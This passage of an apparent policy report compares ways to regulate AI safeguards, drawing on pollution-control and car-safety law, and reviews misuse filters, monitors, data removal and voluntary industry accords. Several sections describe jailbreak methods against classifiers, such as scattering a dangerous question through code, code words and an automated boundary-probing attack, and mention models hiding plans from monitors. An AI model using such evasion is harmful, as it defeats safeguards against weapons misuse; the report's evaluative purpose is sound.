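| State of the art | It is advanced, and preferably something comparable has worked in the field | Checking every token during training, as OpenAI began to do in 2026 |
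| State of science and technology | Current science shows that the precaution is necessary | Protection against a model that hides its plans from the monitor |

The highest level, unlike the others, does not limit the required precautions to what engineers can currently build, as Germany's Constitutional Court explained for nuclear plants in the Kalkar case. If science shows that a precaution is necessary and nobody can provide it yet, a plant does not get a licence. A rule at this level therefore works much like a risk threshold, because it can stop a project that uses the best existing methods.

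The EU Code uses the phrase "state of the art", the middle level in Germany, but its definition mentions the forefront of research, which sounds more like the highest level. The memo's availability criterion brings the standard closer to the middle level because it excludes measures that nobody can adopt yet. That makes the duty easier to comply with, but the duty could not stop a release, whereas the German nuclear standard could.

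### The tugboats without radios

American negligence law also addresses companies that follow common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered two tugboats that had towed barges into a storm. Two barges sank, and the owners of the cargo sued. According to H2O's casebook entry on the case, they argued that the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, and that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the reports.

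Judge Learned Hand rejected the tug owners' defense that only one company in their business supplied radios. The others relied on sets that belonged to the crew, and on these tugs the crew's sets were broken. A good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that courts decide what is required, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Judges still quoted the rule decades later. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* collects later citations, including a case from 2000 in which a trucker ignored temperature instructions because they were missing from the shipping document.

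An AI developer could lose in the same way. Suppose a supplier sells a misuse filter that adds 1 percent to computing costs, and only one developer uses it. If someone then uses another developer's model in an attack that the filter would probably have stopped, the fact that most developers didn't use the filter would be a weak defence.

But the radio was an easy case. Anyone could buy one, it worked on any tug, and the captains could testify about what they would have done. Many AI safeguards exist only inside the company that built them, and it may be impossible to show that one of them would have prevented a particular attack. Courts also consider the question only after a loss, so relying on them is a poor way to discover that the whole industry's biological safeguards are too weak.

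### How good is a filter?

Developers have published more figures on misuse filters than on any other safeguard, so these filters are a good test of whether "best" has a usable meaning. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published recommendations for evaluating them, with a template for developers.

One measure of a safety method is the share of attacks that succeed against it. In early 2025, Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get dangerous answers. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

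That figure depends on the attacks used. Real attackers keep changing their approach until something works, and they can share any trick they find. Evaluators therefore also measure how long skilled people need to find a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that gets answers to nearly any dangerous question. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found one in about 10 minutes for one model and in more than seven hours for another released six months later. It had still found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested.

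Anthropic described a second generation of its classifiers in January 2026. The new design examines each answer together with the request that produced it, because attackers had learned to make each look harmless on its own. Some split a dangerous question into fragments and scattered them through computer code. Others told the model to use code words, so that an answer about chemicals seemed to be about food flavourings. In 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

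A month later, researchers at the AI Security Institute published an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which gradually finds a way past a filter by checking only whether each attempt was blocked. It produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and also beat the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. A filter that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort was therefore still vulnerable to an automated attack. But the attack triggers a huge number of blocks, and a developer that watches for suspicious accounts has a good chance of catching it, so how well the filter works depends partly on the developer's other safeguards.

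### What wrongful refusals cost

A filter can stop every attack by blocking every request, so its success rate means little without the rate at which it refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reported that its second generation of classifiers refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic and adds about 1 percent to computing costs, while the first generation added nearly a quarter. This improvement shows that the "best" method can change within a year.

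The following example uses invented figures for two filters. Each handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests that get through | 5% | 2% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous requests that get through each day | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless requests blocked each day | 50,000 | 400,000 |

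Neither filter is better on both counts. B stops three more dangerous requests a day but also blocks 350,000 more harmless ones, or about 117,000 for each additional dangerous request it stops. This figure is comparable in kind to the cost of removing the last 80 tonnes of pollution from a factory. To decide whether the added protection justifies the extra blocking, a regulator needs a rough estimate of how much harm a dangerous request does, and a best-available rule was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

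An average rate of wrongful refusals also doesn't show which users are refused. For a filter against biological weapons, they are mostly biologists. If 1 percent of all requests are about biology and every wrongful refusal falls on those, filter A blocks about 5 percent of harmless biology requests and filter B about 40 percent. A university laboratory would find filter B nearly useless. Developers can exempt vetted users, as Anthropic does, but then the vetting is part of the safeguard and someone has to judge that too.

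Most filters have an adjustable cutoff, so a regulator could compare the two more fairly by setting both to block the same share of harmless requests. If that share were 0.4 percent, A might let only 1 percent of dangerous requests through, and would then be the better filter after all.

### Why two developers' figures may not compare

Developers choose which attacks to test their filters against and what counts as a successful attack. One might count any useful detail from the model as a success, while another counts only an answer that would take someone through most of the steps to a weapon. One might hire professional attackers for months, while another runs a library of old attacks overnight. A developer that reports a 2 percent failure rate against old attacks may well have a worse filter than one that reports 10 percent against professionals.

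The models behind the filters also differ. A weak filter does little damage if the model can provide little information about pathogens. A developer that bans accounts after three blocked requests can also tolerate a weaker filter than one that never bans anyone.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* notes that the variety of developers' methods has encouraged experimentation but made it difficult to compare how well their safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledged in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the science of measuring AI safety was still relatively immature.

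The straightforward remedy is for one independent team to attack every developer's filter with the same effort and grade the answers in the same way. This would remove most of the differences that come from developers' own testing choices, although luck against particular filters could still affect the ranking. The team would also need access to every developer's system.

### Where a method ends and a system begins

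In EU rules for factories, "techniques" includes both the equipment in a plant and how operators run it. If AI law used the same definition, a rule requiring the best available techniques would cover procedures, such as who reads a monitor's alerts and who can stop a training run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, contains many procedures of this kind. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It describes a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. According to the Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review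 the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

An inspector could easily check whether a company has a veto or an automatic stop. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI's dissenting report is better than another company's review committee, because the result depends on how good the critic is and whether anyone listens. American agencies have avoided ranking procedures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation during training or testing. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. The agencies expect the details to keep changing as new technical solutions emerge.

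Ranking single methods can also give the wrong answer, because safeguards work together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers that run from isolated research environments to monitoring and blocking after release. Suppose a developer has a filter that stops 90 of every 100 attacks and wants to add a monitor. Monitor C stops 95 of the 100 by itself, but the five it misses also get past the filter, so five attacks still succeed. Monitor D stops only 85 percent, but it does equally well against the attacks that the filter misses, so only one or two succeed. A rule that required the monitor that stops the most attacks by itself would require C, leaving the developer less safe than if it had chosen D.

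A regulator could avoid this by comparing whole systems, but that would require much the same estimates as enforcing a threshold.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the model weights, so that anyone could download and run the model. It had first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

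| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

A criminal with ten software flaws to exploit would therefore succeed with about eight instead of nine. Removing the material prevented about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made over the old one (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Most of the increase probably came from better general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

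Moonshot aimed only to keep the release from pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, not to make the model harmless. It met that aim when compared with DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro but lower than the version with the material. This standard only makes sense if the baseline is what people can already download, and each new release raises that baseline for the next company.

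Whether removing the material was the "best technique" depends on whether the developer publishes its model's weights. Anthropic or OpenAI could keep the more capable version on their own servers, offer it to vetted security researchers, watch for misuse and withdraw it if something went wrong. For them, removing the data would make the model less useful to defenders and add little protection beyond what a filter and account checks provide. A company that publishes its weights has none of these options, because users can delete the filter and the company has no accounts to suspend and no way to recall the model. Changing what the model learns is one of the few safeguards that still work after users download it.

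In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained small models from scratch without text related to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after a fairly long attempt to teach it to them, although they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Moonshot's method is probably weaker and may survive such training only partly. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the base may still contain much of what Moonshot left out. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than making a pathogen overlaps with ordinary biology.

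The technique has mixed results on the memo's three criteria. It is clearly available, since Moonshot used it on a model close to the frontier, and the burden seems small, because the released model nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Verifiability is less clear. Maier notes that Moonshot's announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report. Once the weights were public, in early November, anyone could test the released model. But to measure how much the removal achieved, they would also need the version that scored 90.5 percent, and publishing that version would release what Moonshot had removed.

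A regulator would also have to decide which models to compare. If it put all frontier models in one category, downloadable models would have to be as well protected as those that stay on a company's servers. None could be at this level of hacking skill, so the rule would in practice ban their release. If downloadable models had their own category, the best available technique might be Moonshot's, and the law would be most lenient about the releases that nobody can undo. The EPA has usually let applicants build what they want and asked only for the best controls on it, and following that precedent would favour separate categories. A risk threshold avoids the problem because it would apply equally to both kinds of model.

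The AI Security Institute reports on its website that recent downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, even an excellent safeguard on a closed model delays criminals' access to that level of hacking ability by only about half a year.

### A small field with many secrets

The US minimum standard for toxic air pollution is based on the best-performing 12 percent of plants. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight leading AI developers, and 12 percent of them would be about one company. In the same comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no public safety framework for three of the eight. A rule based on an average would therefore depend heavily on companies that had published no framework.

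If the regulator bases its standard on a single leading company instead, it has to decide what that company must lead in. One developer may have the best filters, another the best protection for its model weights and a third the best monitoring. A regulator that took the best of each would create a standard that no single developer fully meets. American industry groups made this complaint about toxic air standards in which the EPA took the best result for each pollutant from different plants. The complaint has merit where the controls interfere with one another. In AI, safety measures probably compete mainly for staff and computing power. A company can buy more of both, so the complaint would be weaker but would still have some merit.

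Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether a method is available. If a developer has trained a filter on confidential information about weapons, a competitor can't copy it, even if they know it exists. A regulator could require the developer to share the method, but other companies would then pay nothing for an invention that cost their rival a great deal. The regulator could instead require only the result and let each company choose its own method, as most pollution limits do, but a company that doesn't know how the leader achieved the result would find it hard to comply.

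For some dangers, no adequate method exists. The AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Under the memo's process, experts would record the gap and wait for someone to fill it, but the published proposal would not stop a developer from releasing models in the meantime.

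### Who might decide

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, because it already enforces the duty to use the state of the art. It would need enough experts to argue with companies that know far more about their own systems. Writing the methods into the law instead would be risky. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the European think tank interface, points out that very specific rules can be obsolete before they take effect. Formal standards bodies could supply the detail, but they usually take years to agree on a standard, and companies provide many of the people who write it.

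In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, during development. The institute plans to work out better practices with developers and others. These could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to make them compulsory.

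The institute is probably the government body best able to compare safeguards, since it has spent three years testing models and breaking filters. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. It might therefore hesitate to announce that one company's filter was much worse than another's. The parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the lack of such a power among the gaps in British policy, along with the lack of independent checks on safety claims and of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

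Governments have started to agree on how to test models, which would help any of these bodies. A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared testing methods would make it easier to compare two developers' filters, but they would not determine how strict a filter has to be.

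In the United States, AI companies are deciding for themselves what counts as the best available method. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes several deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation and considers it in many ways a positive step.

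A minimum internal standard differs from a best-available rule because each company can set its minimum at or below what it already does. An auditor who checks a company against its own standard has no reason to ask whether a competitor does better. The six documents could still be useful if the companies published them, because a regulator or customer could then see which company promises the most. They might also matter in court. A company that had met its own minimum, and even matched the other five, could still be held liable, as the tug owners were, if a better safeguard had been cheap and easy to get.

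## What each design does to innovation

Requiring companies to match the best safeguard in use achieves little if that safeguard is poor, so it matters whether a rule gives anyone a reason to invent a better one. Economists have studied this question in pollution control for decades. Their results are easier to apply to AI if we separate two kinds of innovation. Safety innovation reduces harm or lowers the cost of reducing it, such as a scrubber that catches more sulphur or a monitor that needs less computing power. Product innovation improves what the company sells, such as a car with a smoother engine or a model that writes better code.

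### What an invention is worth

Suppose a coal-fired power station would release 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without controls. The law requires it to remove 90 percent, because existing scrubbers can do that, so it releases 10,000 tons. Two inventors approach the operator. One offers a scrubber that also removes 90 percent but costs $600,000 a year less. The other offers one that removes 95 percent, which would halve the remaining pollution, but costs $500,000 a year more.

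| Rule | Yearly gain from the cheaper scrubber | Yearly gain from the cleaner scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 90 percent rule | $600,000 | A loss of $500,000 |
| Tradable permits at $300 a ton | $600,000 | $1 million |
| Tradable permits at $100 a ton | $600,000 | Nothing |

Under the fixed rule, nobody would buy the cleaner scrubber. If the operator instead needs a permit for each ton it releases, the cleaner scrubber frees 5,000 permits for it to sell. A tax on each ton would create the same incentive. But the strength of that incentive depends on the price per ton. Before the United States began trading sulphur dioxide permits, forecasters expected early prices of $250 to $350 a ton. Prices soon fell to around $100, according to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001).

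Some scholars doubt that permit trading encourages more invention overall. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) cites the legal scholar David Driesen, who points out that a plant where cutting pollution is expensive can buy permits instead of looking for a better technique. Trading therefore strengthens the incentive to innovate for companies that can cut pollution cheaply and weakens it for the rest.

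A risk threshold works like the 90 percent rule as long as a developer can easily meet it, since the developer gains from a cheaper filter but not from a stronger one. But AI models are becoming more capable of doing harm, whereas a power station doesn't get dirtier every year. Once a developer has reached the threshold, it needs a stronger filter to release its next model. Under a best-available rule, it could release that model with the same filter as everyone else, so it would need some other reason to invent a better one.

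A technology-forcing rule encourages invention only if companies expect the government to enforce it. Let I be the cost of the research, q the chance that it succeeds before the deadline, F what the company loses if it can't sell its product, and p the chance that the government enforces the rule. The research is worth paying for if

p × q × F > I.

If the research costs $200 million and has a 60 percent chance of success, and the company would lose $1 billion if it couldn't sell its product, the research is worthwhile when p is above one in three.

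But p depends on what the other companies do. A government will probably postpone the deadline if enforcing it would shut down a whole industry, and is more likely to enforce it if it only has to punish a few laggards. Suppose p is 10 percent if every other company fails and 80 percent if at least one succeeds. A company that expects its rivals to fail can expect a benefit of only $60 million from $200 million of research, so it doesn't do the research. If they all reason this way, they all fail and the government probably postpones the deadline. If one company is known to be close to succeeding, the expected benefit to each of the others rises to $480 million.

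### Scrubbers before and after permit trading

American power stations have operated under both a fixed rule and tradable permits. Most coal plants begun after September 1978 had to install a scrubber that removed 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, or 70 percent if their emissions were already very low. Congress replaced this requirement with tradable permits in 1990, and trading began in 1995.

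Popp studied 180 scrubbers that power stations installed between the early 1970s and 1997. Of the 41 subject to the 90 percent rule, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent and only 17 percent removed more. Of the 26 installed under the 1990 law, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent.

To find out whether new inventions were responsible, Popp counted patents for controlling sulphur dioxide, giving older ones less weight and allowing time for new ones to spread. He also adjusted for other influences, such as the price of low-sulphur coal. Patents from before the 1990 law had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide scrubbers removed. An average year's patents from 1992 to 1997 raised the share removed by about 1.6 percentage points four years later. For a scrubber that had been removing 90 percent, that increase cuts the remaining pollution by 16 percent.

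The earlier patents did make scrubbers cheaper to run, each cutting a scrubber's running costs by an average of about $4,000 a year, out of roughly $3 million. Popp estimated that the savings from one patent were worth about $6 million to the whole industry, while a typical American patent cost about $1.5 million in research. So the fixed rule encouraged useful invention, but it benefited companies, or their customers if prices fell, rather than people breathing the air.

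This is close to what the theory predicts, although 26 scrubbers is a small sample. The 1990 law also gave some plants extra permits for removing at least 90 percent, which may explain part of the improvement. Trading did not increase invention, and the average number of patents fell from 71 a year to 66. Emissions still fell substantially, largely because many plants switched to low-sulphur coal, which had become much cheaper after the government deregulated the railways. Fuel switching accounted for about 55 percent of the reduction in 1995.

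*Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology* (Bellas, 1998) found no significant progress in American scrubbers, based on data on their design, performance and costs, although individual scrubbers tended to become cheaper to run as they aged. Almost all the scrubbers in the study predated permit trading. Bellas also used time as a proxy for technical progress, which could miss bursts of invention that would show up in Popp's patent data. Bellas and Ian Lange later compared costs under the two systems in *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation* (2005). Scrubbers were cheaper to buy and run after the 1990 law, but costs seem to have dropped once rather than continuing to fall, possibly because manufacturers had to cut their prices when scrubbers began to compete with low-sulphur coal.

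### The case for the old standards

Taylor and colleagues are much more positive about the rules that came before trading. They combined more than a century of patents with interviews, conference papers, research budgets and the operating records of 88 power plants.

London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926, and the US government had paid for research since the 1950s, but American inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year before the late 1960s. After Congress created national air standards in 1970, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to 16 during the 1970s. In one statistical test, the timing of new laws and a serious attempt to pass one explained 39 percent of the variation in patents, while public research spending explained 4 percent. Inventors also responded to rules they only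 expected. Patenting reached one of its peaks in 1988, when Congress was considering an acid rain law that it did not pass.

The cost of building a standard scrubber fell by half over about twenty years. Each time the total electricity from plants with scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating and maintaining them fell by about 17 percent. By 1989 the best scrubbers already removed 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide. Taylor and colleagues therefore reject the claim that permit trading was better at encouraging innovation, since most of the improvement happened before trading began.

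Taylor and colleagues show that by 1989 a scrubber could remove 95 percent, while Popp shows that most plants under the fixed rule didn't install one that removed that much. Both findings can be true, because a plant gained nothing from exceeding 90 percent. But Popp also tested whether inventions from the 1970s might have taken a long time to reach power stations, and still found almost no effect on removal. Bellas's result is harder to reconcile with the halving of construction costs. Taylor and colleagues used cost projections for a standard plant, whereas Bellas used data from real plants, whose costs vary for many reasons.

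Rules also influenced which techniques people worked on. Patents for cleaning coal before burning it grew rapidly in the early 1970s, but commercial versions removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur, and patenting collapsed after the government adopted the stricter standard in 1979. This was probably good, since researchers turned to more effective techniques. The 1990 law had a similar effect on cheap "dry" scrubbers, which removed a moderate share of the pollution. Inventors had expected a large market for them, but power companies found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal at many plants and install a few very effective scrubbers at others.

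### Refineries that traded lead

The phase-out of leaded petrol in the US is better evidence about who adopts a technique than about who invents one. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts that the government began the phase-out in 1974 by requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with catalytic converters. Refineries had used lead to stop engines from knocking, and had to find other ways to do this. From late 1982 to 1987, a refinery that used less lead than its limit could sell the unused allowance to another refinery. The limit on lead in leaded petrol fell from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986.

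In 2003 Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell published a study of when refineries adopted a process that makes better petrol without lead. They used data from 1971 to 1995 to estimate how each refinery's chance of adopting the process changed with its size, its equipment and the rules. Stricter limits led more refineries to adopt it. Trading in lead rights directed investment to where it was cheapest, because refineries with low costs became more likely to adopt the process relative to those with high costs, which could buy rights instead.

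The process already existed, so the study measures the spread of a safety technique, not its invention. A best-available rule is also mainly meant to spread good techniques, but it would have made the high-cost refineries invest too. Trading was probably better for lead, apart from local effects, because it achieved the same total reduction at a lower cost. But an AI developer with a weak filter shouldn't be able to pay other developers instead of improving it, because attackers would choose its model.

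### Does regulation help or harm other research?

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter suggested that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive by pushing them to innovate. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) separates three versions of this "Porter hypothesis". The narrow version is that only certain rules encourage innovation, especially those that set a result and let companies choose the method. The weak version is that rules encourage some kinds of innovation, possibly at the expense of more profitable research. The strong version is that rules lead companies to profitable improvements they had overlooked, so that regulation can pay for itself.

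Jaffe and Palmer studied American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to around 1990, using a government survey of what companies spent to comply with pollution rules. They looked at changes within each industry so that research-heavy industries such as chemicals would not distort the result. When an industry's compliance spending rose, its research spending tended to rise soon afterwards, by about 0.15 percent for each 1 percent increase in compliance costs, according to a 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues. But Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence of any effect on the number of successful patent applications.

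Jaffe and Palmer counted all research and all patents, including those unrelated to pollution. The extra research may have produced cleaner processes that companies didn't patent, or it may have produced little of value. Compliance spending is also an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, because a company that finds a clever solution spends less. The study therefore doesn't test the strong version of Porter's idea, and they don't claim that it does.

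In a similar study published in 2003, Smita Brunnermeier and Mark Cohen counted only environmental patents, covering the years 1983 to 1992. They found that these patents increased slightly when compliance spending rose, but that more frequent inspections under existing rules had no additional effect. Companies may already have expected the government to enforce those rules, so the result doesn't show that enforcement is unimportant.

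Later studies disagree about which kind of rule works best. In a study of European countries, Fabrizi and colleagues (2018) found that market-based policies increased green patents, while non-market policies mostly had no clear effect. Hassan and Rousselière (2022) found that non-market policies had a positive effect. The broad categories may partly explain the disagreement. A 90 percent scrubber rule that most plants can already meet and a rule that requires an unproven engine both count as non-market policies, although they give companies different reasons to invent.

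### The catalytic converter

The 1970 Clean Air Act required 90 percent cuts in emissions from new cars, a much more ambitious goal than that of the scrubber rules, although carmakers could use any technology to reach it, as the National Research Council notes. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, an industry group for makers of emission controls, explains that most legislators thought the industry would develop the necessary technology only under pressure.

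The deadlines slipped, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe.

| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original deadline | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a weaker limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The carmakers asked for more time in 1972, and the EPA refused. A federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider, partly because the court thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do great economic damage. The EPA then granted an extra year but set interim limits strict enough to make most carmakers install converters on their 1975 models. Further delays followed until Congress fixed the final dates in 1977.

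The first catalytic converters used metals such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Removing nitrogen oxides at the same time was harder, because a three-way converter can do it only if the engine burns almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel. Carmakers therefore added an oxygen sensor and a computer to control the mixture. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, computer control also made engines start more reliably and use fuel more efficiently, so in this case a safety rule also led to product innovation.

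Honda, a small competitor, instead showed by the end of 1972 that an engine with a special combustion chamber could meet the original 1975 limits without a converter. The American carmakers had told the government that those limits were impossible to meet. Honda's result raises p in the simple model above, because the government could enforce the rule without closing the whole industry. It also shows the advantage of setting a limit rather than requiring a device.

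### Why companies believed the deadline

The government repeatedly postponed the limits, but companies still invested heavily. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) treats the government's ability to enforce the standards as central to this case. Under the 1970 Act, a carmaker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold that did not meet the limits. That was several times the price of a typical new car.

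*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emission limits with a 1970 rule meant to put airbags in cars. The government wanted automatic protection for front seats by July 1973, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave argue that how the government implemented each rule had a large effect on the result. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Gerard and Lave's earlier work, the EPA was more credible because only Congress could grant long delays, while the car safety agency could postpone its own deadlines.

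Lee and colleagues are not convinced that this explains the difference, because Gerard and Lave assume carmakers could have developed both technologies in time. An early airbag that works in a test may not be ready for millions of cars, and making one reliable required close cooperation between carmakers and their suppliers. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of an agency's credibility from the effect of difficult engineering. Gerard and Lave's explanation is plausible, but a regulator can't assume that firm enforcement will always produce the technology on time.

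The evidence that the standards themselves led to invention is stronger. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) combined patents with interviews, engineering papers and cost trends, and concluded that high standards played an important role in forcing innovation and influenced its later direction. Component suppliers were an important source of inventions in the 1970s, but carmakers gradually took the lead. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) examined patents in relation to the standards enacted between 1970 and 1998, and also found that both groups introduced more advanced controls.

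These studies measure safety innovation, so they don't show what other research the carmakers gave up. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 percent since standards began in 1967. They attribute most of this decline to the standards, but find that the standards are not the cheapest way to reduce pollution, partly because they do nothing to remove old, dirty cars from the road. A rule on new AI models would likewise not affect models that people have already downloaded.

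### California's electric cars

In 1990, twenty years after the Clean Air Act, California tried an even harder target. It required the largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the new cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, 5 percent by 2001 and 10 percent by 2003, which in practice meant selling battery-powered cars.

The batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 an expert panel advised that better ones would not be ready in time. The state then dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent target for 2003. The carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road as a demonstration. General Motors built about 1,100 of its EV1 model, leased them and later took them back. Some carmakers sued, and by 2003 California had changed the rules so that carmakers could comply mainly with hybrids, very clean petrol cars and a small number of fuel-cell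 vehicles.

Electric cars reached about 10 percent of new sales in California in the early 2020s, almost two decades later than the original mandate required. By 2024, they and plug-in hybrids made up about a quarter. Lithium-ion batteries improved largely because people wanted better phones and laptops, and later because governments in several countries subsidised electric cars, so the mandate does not deserve most of the credit.

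California's mandate did help in another way, by letting companies that exceeded their quota sell credits to those that fell short. In early 2013, Tesla received about $68 million from credits in a single quarter and reported its first quarterly profit, of about $11 million. The credits gave a new company a reason to exceed the target, which a quota alone would not have done. The target's future is uncertain because Congress voted in 2025 to revoke the federal permission for California's newest version, and the state went to court.

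California's retreat in 1996 shows a basic difficulty with technology forcing. If the state had kept the 1998 deadline, carmakers would probably have sold a few expensive cars with poor batteries, or paid fines. But each time the state relaxed the rule, companies had more reason to expect that it would do so again.

### Paying for safety research

A government could reward invention directly instead of requiring a result. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) proposes tax credits for AI safety research, preference in government purchasing for systems with verified safety, and a prize for important advances. Arbel models the tax credit on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which led drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. He says AI companies already have plenty of money, so the incentives are meant to change where they direct their resources. For example, he says OpenAI promised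 its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1 to 2 percent.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise simply because models become more capable, so ordinary product innovation can look like safety innovation. Much of companies' work makes models both safer and more useful, so they could claim a subsidy for research they would have done anyway. Arbel thinks they would have little reason to build an elaborate scheme to misuse a modest subsidy, but claiming it for such research would not require one.

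The history of scrubbers is also a reason to doubt that subsidies alone would be enough. The government funded research for years before there was a market, but inventors filed few patents in that period. Taylor and colleagues found that public support was useful once rules had created demand. A government-funded test site in Kentucky was key to developing the scrubbers that plants use today, and a regular conference helped engineers share what they had learned. Subsidies for AI safeguards would probably also work best alongside a rule that gives companies a reason to use the results.

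### Anthropic's filters

Karnofsky gives the clearest account of a policy forcing an invention in AI. He credits Anthropic's threshold policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. He writes that researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to make models resist jailbreaks.

Inventing the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that run the models and keep updating both, and outside companies that offered Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views on what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some teams would have cared about the filters, and protection would have been weak.

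The next targets, including protection against state-backed hackers, had no such effect. According to Karnofsky, the company could either try long shots that would probably waste effort or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

Anthropic has since changed how it sets such targets. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and grades its own progress towards them. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. Another is to start "moonshot" research projects on information security. Very hard security problems are therefore now research topics instead of conditions for releasing a model. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep people working towards the goals, but admits this is uncertain.

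This is one insider's account of one company, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its thresholds. It might have built good filters anyway, because a weapons scandal would badly damage its business. Other companies have also introduced filters against biological weapons, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar thresholds, so they don't show what a company would do without them.

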